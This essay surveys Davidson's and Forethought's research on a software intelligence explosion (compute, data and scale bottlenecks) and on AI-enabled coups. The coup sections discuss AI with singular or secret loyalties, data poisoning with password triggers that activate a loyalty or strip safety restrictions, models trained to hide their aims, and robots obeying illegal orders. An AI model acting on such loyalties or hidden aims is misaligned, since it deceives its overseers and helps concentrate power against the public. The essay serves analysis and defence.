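Suppose research output is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. When software efficiency doubles, labour doubles but the number of chips doesn't, so research speeds up by only 41%. This halves the effective return, so an explosion requires r to be above 2 instead of above 1. The image-recognition estimate of 1.4 becomes 0.7, and progress would slow down. Part of the past progress credited to researchers may also have come from their growing supply of chips, which would lower the figure further.

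Epoch AI made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that beyond a certain point no amount of labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Both sides used the constant elasticity of substitution function from his 2023 model, but with labour and chips as the inputs. If the inputs have equal weight and labour becomes unlimited, research can run at most 2^(−1/ρ) times its current speed. Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six. With ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32, and with ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024. Davidson's 2023 value of −0.5, which he had used for shortages of work on particular tasks, would give four.

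Davidson thinks the right value is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range the ceiling makes little difference until AI does about 100,000 times as much research work as people do. He argues that the economists' figures come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varies by about a factor of two, which is far too little to support conclusions about a change of several orders of magnitude. Those figures also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

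His other main argument is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the total supply grew throughout that decade and researchers could run far more small and medium-sized experiments each year.

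Training each new generation of AI also takes months. Eth and Davidson replied that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, developers could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the system more powerful.

In April 2025 Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Other researchers give very different answers, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

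### Data

Davidson's 2023 model left out data, and his calculations with r do not treat it separately either. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that surpasses people at everything. Getting good at most things takes practice, and AI companies lack the data their systems would need for it. Reed argues that learning from fewer examples doesn't solve this, because the relevant examples don't exist for most activities. AI would have to gain experience by working in the world, which is slow and expensive.

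Reed's argument is mainly about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and Davidson answered this kind of objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects AI researchers to invent methods that learn from as few examples as people need. Learning methods usually carry over to new fields, even though trained systems often do badly outside their own. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was made for text but also works for images and sound. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from for each job. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

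This is a reasonable answer for jobs that people already do, if employers agree to the recordings. It doesn't help with work nobody has done yet, such as running a new kind of factory, so Reed's point still holds for that work.

Data could also slow down the explosion itself. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models and training methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. If the same holds at larger scales, estimates of r partly measure how fast companies have been collecting what people already know.

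Davidson concedes that this source will run short. Once AI outperforms the best human experts, they can no longer supply better examples, and AI will have to make its own. He also describes a "paradigm tax", meaning that AI may be worse at using techniques it invents than those it learned from people. Today's AI understands current techniques partly because people have written millions of pages and programs about them, and no such body of writing will exist when AI invents a new one.

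Davidson expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they should make every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if steps that would have taken 4, 3 and 2.25 months each took 50% longer, they would take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and each would still be shorter than the last. The argument fails if good data becomes harder to make the further AI moves beyond human ability, since that would lower r. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion, but he thinks they could significantly delay the point at which AI can do all AI research.

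### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input. The design might make a run of 1e20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress in algorithms at the largest scales came from a single change whose benefit depends on scale, the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer.

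In the past, companies found an algorithm and then used it in ever larger training runs, so its measured benefit kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, the benefit would stay near its initial size, which is a problem for estimates of r.

Davidson has changed his mind about how serious this is. In September 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. On 26 November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he concluded that the effect is probably small. He reasoned that AI companies likely measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between discovering an algorithm and measuring its benefit.

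He illustrates the correction with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 1e26 FLOP, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test would be to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 1e25 FLOP. If matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5e25 FLOP, the efficiency gain that matters for an explosion is a factor of 2.5.

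On a logarithmic scale, the correction in this example lowers the growth of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.4 would fall to just under 1.1, still above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and the correction could be larger for published estimates that span many years, such as the one for image recognition.

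The podcast with Tillman also covers the problem that automated researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips, so each would have little compute for experiments. An algorithm that works well only at large scale can look useless in small tests, and the researchers might discard ideas they need. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* nevertheless treats scale dependence as a possible argument either for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

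### AI's share of the research in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. This fits fairly well with the bottleneck formula in Davidson's 2023 model, in which automating 26% of research tasks speeds up research by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.5, although work that Claude leads under supervision is not fully automated.

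The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Anthropic's acceleration may come from training models to reason, a gain OpenAI made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025. If this explanation is right, the doubling is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

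Davidson largely accepted the METR report. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he called it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. The two claims need separate evidence because AI could take over all the research next year and progress could still slow if r is below 1. Davidson dates the start of an explosion to when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Neither Anthropic's 26% nor METR's doubling measures that directly.

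Sceptics doubt that full automation is so close. David Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based projections of how long a task AI can complete. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

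Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They point to a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. The gap matters for AI research because much of research is choosing which problem to work on, and those choices have no checkable answer. These objections mainly concern when AI will be able to do all the research, and they don't settle the value of r.

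OpenAI has published results that bear more directly on r. They show how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A late start on reasoning training can't easily explain this, because that training comes after pretraining, but larger training runs or better data about code could. The results don't separate these causes from better algorithms, so r can't be calculated from them. To separate them, Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well each year's new algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute, and how much compute the old algorithms would need to match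 them.

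## How a small group could seize power with advanced AI

If AI research accelerated at one company and not at its rivals, whoever controlled that company would soon have far more capable AI than anyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could seize power by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. It names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, even in an established democracy.

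### Doing without supporters

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to help. A coup can succeed with very few active participants, but only if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In mature democracies, coup attempts are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this check, because a leader would no longer have to persuade anyone to help.

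Davidson told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge because having an educated, free population gave a country an advantage, and that AI could take that advantage away.

By 2030, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. The estimate assumes the company will have enough computing power for about 1e23 operations a second, as Davidson and colleagues expect, and that the brain performs between 1e13 and 1e17 operations a second, the range of existing estimates.

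One danger is what the report calls singular loyalty, where these AI workers are openly loyal to the head of an institution. Leaders have reasons to want this even if they aren't planning a coup. They also have legitimate authority to give orders, so it is hard to specify when AI should refuse. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, and in some situations the robots obey illegal orders.

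An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies, because once AI does their companies' research, few people may be watching how the next systems are built. An AI with a secret loyalty could help pass it on to those systems, including ones that armies later buy. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims when the report came out, but Davidson and colleagues called this deception basic and easy to discover.

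Even if armies and governments automated very little, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public, and employees could lose their access once AI does their jobs. A chief executive or senior official could keep their access and use the AI to plan strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in a constitution. They would also be better placed to make other AI systems loyal to them, openly or in secret.

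### What would survive a slow takeoff

Exclusive access depends most on speed. The coups report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so a company four months ahead of its rivals could have a lead as large as the gap between those two systems. Cotra (2026) makes the same argument in *Could a company overpower nations?*. The top companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If progress became much faster, she argues, a lead of a few months could leave police and armies dependent on the leading company's AI for protection from that company.

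If software progress did not accelerate in this way, growth would depend more on new chips and factories. The companies that make chips and chipmaking machines are spread over many countries, so more people would share in the gains, and rivals would have time to catch up. But Davidson and colleagues think that, whatever the speed of takeoff, a government could create a lead of many years by merging its country's AI projects into one on security grounds.

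Singular loyalty requires capable AI in important institutions, but not a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A president could replace officials over a decade and use cheap AI labour for surveillance and censorship. If taxes on AI companies came to fund the state, the president would also have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. A slow takeoff gives courts and legislatures more time to object. It also makes secret loyalties easier to find, since auditors would have AI about as good as the systems they were testing.

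People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. Once AI is more competitive than people in almost every role, that need disappears, and people could permanently lose influence even if nobody tried to seize power. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, has described a related danger. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with her, Hadshar thinks an elite with powerful AI could bypass the usual checks and balances while elections continued.

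### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A coup in the country that leads in AI would matter far more if that country came to dominate the others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asked whether it could do so through economic growth alone. He described his conclusions as "lightly held".

Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that after AGI, growth could instead speed up as an economy gets larger, because output can pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output. He illustrates this with the formula

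Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, so the larger economy pulls away. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another. In the formula it becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), which no real economy could do, but the gap widens well before then. Halfway to that date the larger economy is three times the size of the other. At 80% of the way it is six times the size, and at 98% it is 51 times.

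Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, but if its economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, as Britain's roughly did in the industrial revolution, its share would rise to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but Davidson thinks a leader might accept a short-term loss for lasting dominance.

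Davidson found it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training techniques from American companies. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that would make its companies richer. A group that had seized power might be able to block them, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy. Davidson thought it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

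In the online discussion of the paper, one reader thought Davidson had overestimated how easily technology would spread. Once AI had replaced human researchers, the reader argued, no people would be left to leak secrets or spy, so even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world. The reply was that the software explosion would eventually run out, other countries would get AI about as good, and they could catch up if building the new factories and robots took many more years. The reader agreed that this might happen if growth were that slow, so the disagreement is about how fast industry would grow after software reached its limits.

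The Forethought paper also discusses whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, which would bring the company to only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that fast enough doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because a software explosion would by then have given the company much stronger AI.

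A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson returned to this idea in November 2026 on a Forethought podcast with Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher. They discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether that could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

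### Rules, enforcement and shared control

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to set rules for legitimate use before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. AI systems should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to give other systems secret loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

A chief executive could ignore a written rule, so the report also calls for technical enforcement. Independent groups would test whether AI systems can be made to break the rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to work even against the company's own senior executives. The third part of the plan divides control. Companies would share information and their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, governments would buy military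 AI from more than one supplier, and legislatures would employ their own technical experts.

The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that nobody could remove all of them alone, and that some people would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity.

Cotra proposes similar rules requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking both. The first rule would prevent exclusive access, but it would also put dangerous capabilities on the market. The coups report proposes sharing such capabilities with selected bodies instead, which avoids some of that risk. Cotra points out that keeping several companies level would tighten the race between them and leave each less time to make its AI safe.

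Making AIs obey the law also has problems. AXRP's podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) covers the "downsides of AIs loyal to the law". In a constitutional crisis, for example, authorities may disagree about what the law is. The coups report adds that a leader with very capable AI advisers could look for loopholes that human soldiers would never take seriously.

Davidson's later work on safeguards is more technical. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note he published with Forethought in January 2026, is about attackers who tamper with an AI's training data. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee or a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend). He thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. He is most concerned about three results: a secret loyalty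 that is always active, a secret loyalty that a password switches on, and a password that removes an AI's safety restrictions. He proposes that one team of researchers try to plant such behaviour while another tries to prevent or detect it, with different plans depending on how secure AI companies are.

Kwon and colleagues have since written a paper that calls secret loyalties "a Serious but Addressable Threat". As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains, they classify a secret loyalty by how wide a range of situations can activate it and how freely the AI can then choose what to do. They want researchers to build examples for others to study and to measure how well existing defences work against them.

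### Objections

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, an essay on which Davidson gave feedback, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI. An attacker would probably have to ask an AI researcher to plant the loyalty, so defenders could look for the request in records of conversations with AI. Few people are plausible beneficiaries, and defenders need to catch a loyalty to each of them only once. Planting a loyalty may also create a way to detect it. AIs from different companies are unlikely to share the same secret loyalty, so one company's AI could check another's.

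These are good reasons for optimism if the leading companies are close together in capability and log everything their executives do. The greatest concern in the coups report is a company that is far ahead and has a chief executive whom nobody monitors. In that case there may be no conversation records to search, and no outside AI good enough to do the checking.

A commenter on the coups report warned that leaders who fear a coup by their opponents might put their own allies in charge of AI companies or race harder against China. One reply was that only one small group can win such a contest, so anyone's chance of being in it is tiny. Davidson and colleagues likewise argue that even powerful people should want strong protections while they don't know who would win. This argument may persuade someone who is unsure of winning, but it gives a head of government with a large lead much less reason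 to cooperate.

Another writer rejects the goal of spreading power widely. Guns give each owner a small, fixed amount of power, the writer argues, but an AI could improve itself until it was as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, so the fewer people who control AGI at first, the better. This argument is a serious problem for proposals to give everyone the strongest AI, but less so for oversight by several institutions, which wouldn't each need their own AI.

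### How likely is it?

The most detailed public estimate, from November 2026, is a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which first appeared in Forethought's newsletter under the name nonplus. The byline doesn't identify the writer, so the figure should not be attributed to Davidson. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the same reasoning gives about 12%, before adding any risk from cases where they don't.

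Routes involving a head of government make up more than half of the 23%. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a government would notice a company's growing power and could step in. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly wrote that governments were much more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies.

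The coups report had already considered this obstacle. It argued that antitrust cases take years, that governments have few powers to act against a particular company, and that an executive with enough money and political influence could cause further delay. It still judged secretly building a private military force to be a riskier and less plausible route for a chief executive. The two works agree on the mechanisms, but nonplus puts more emphasis on the danger from people who already control a state.

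The 23% figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a judgement into parts can reveal inconsistencies, but it adds no new observations. No base rate like those in Davidson's 2021 forecast supports the figure either. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Someone who relied on that record alone would put the risk of a coup in the United States close to zero. Davidson and colleagues argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there won't take part, and that the record would stop being a guide once machines had replaced the soldiers.
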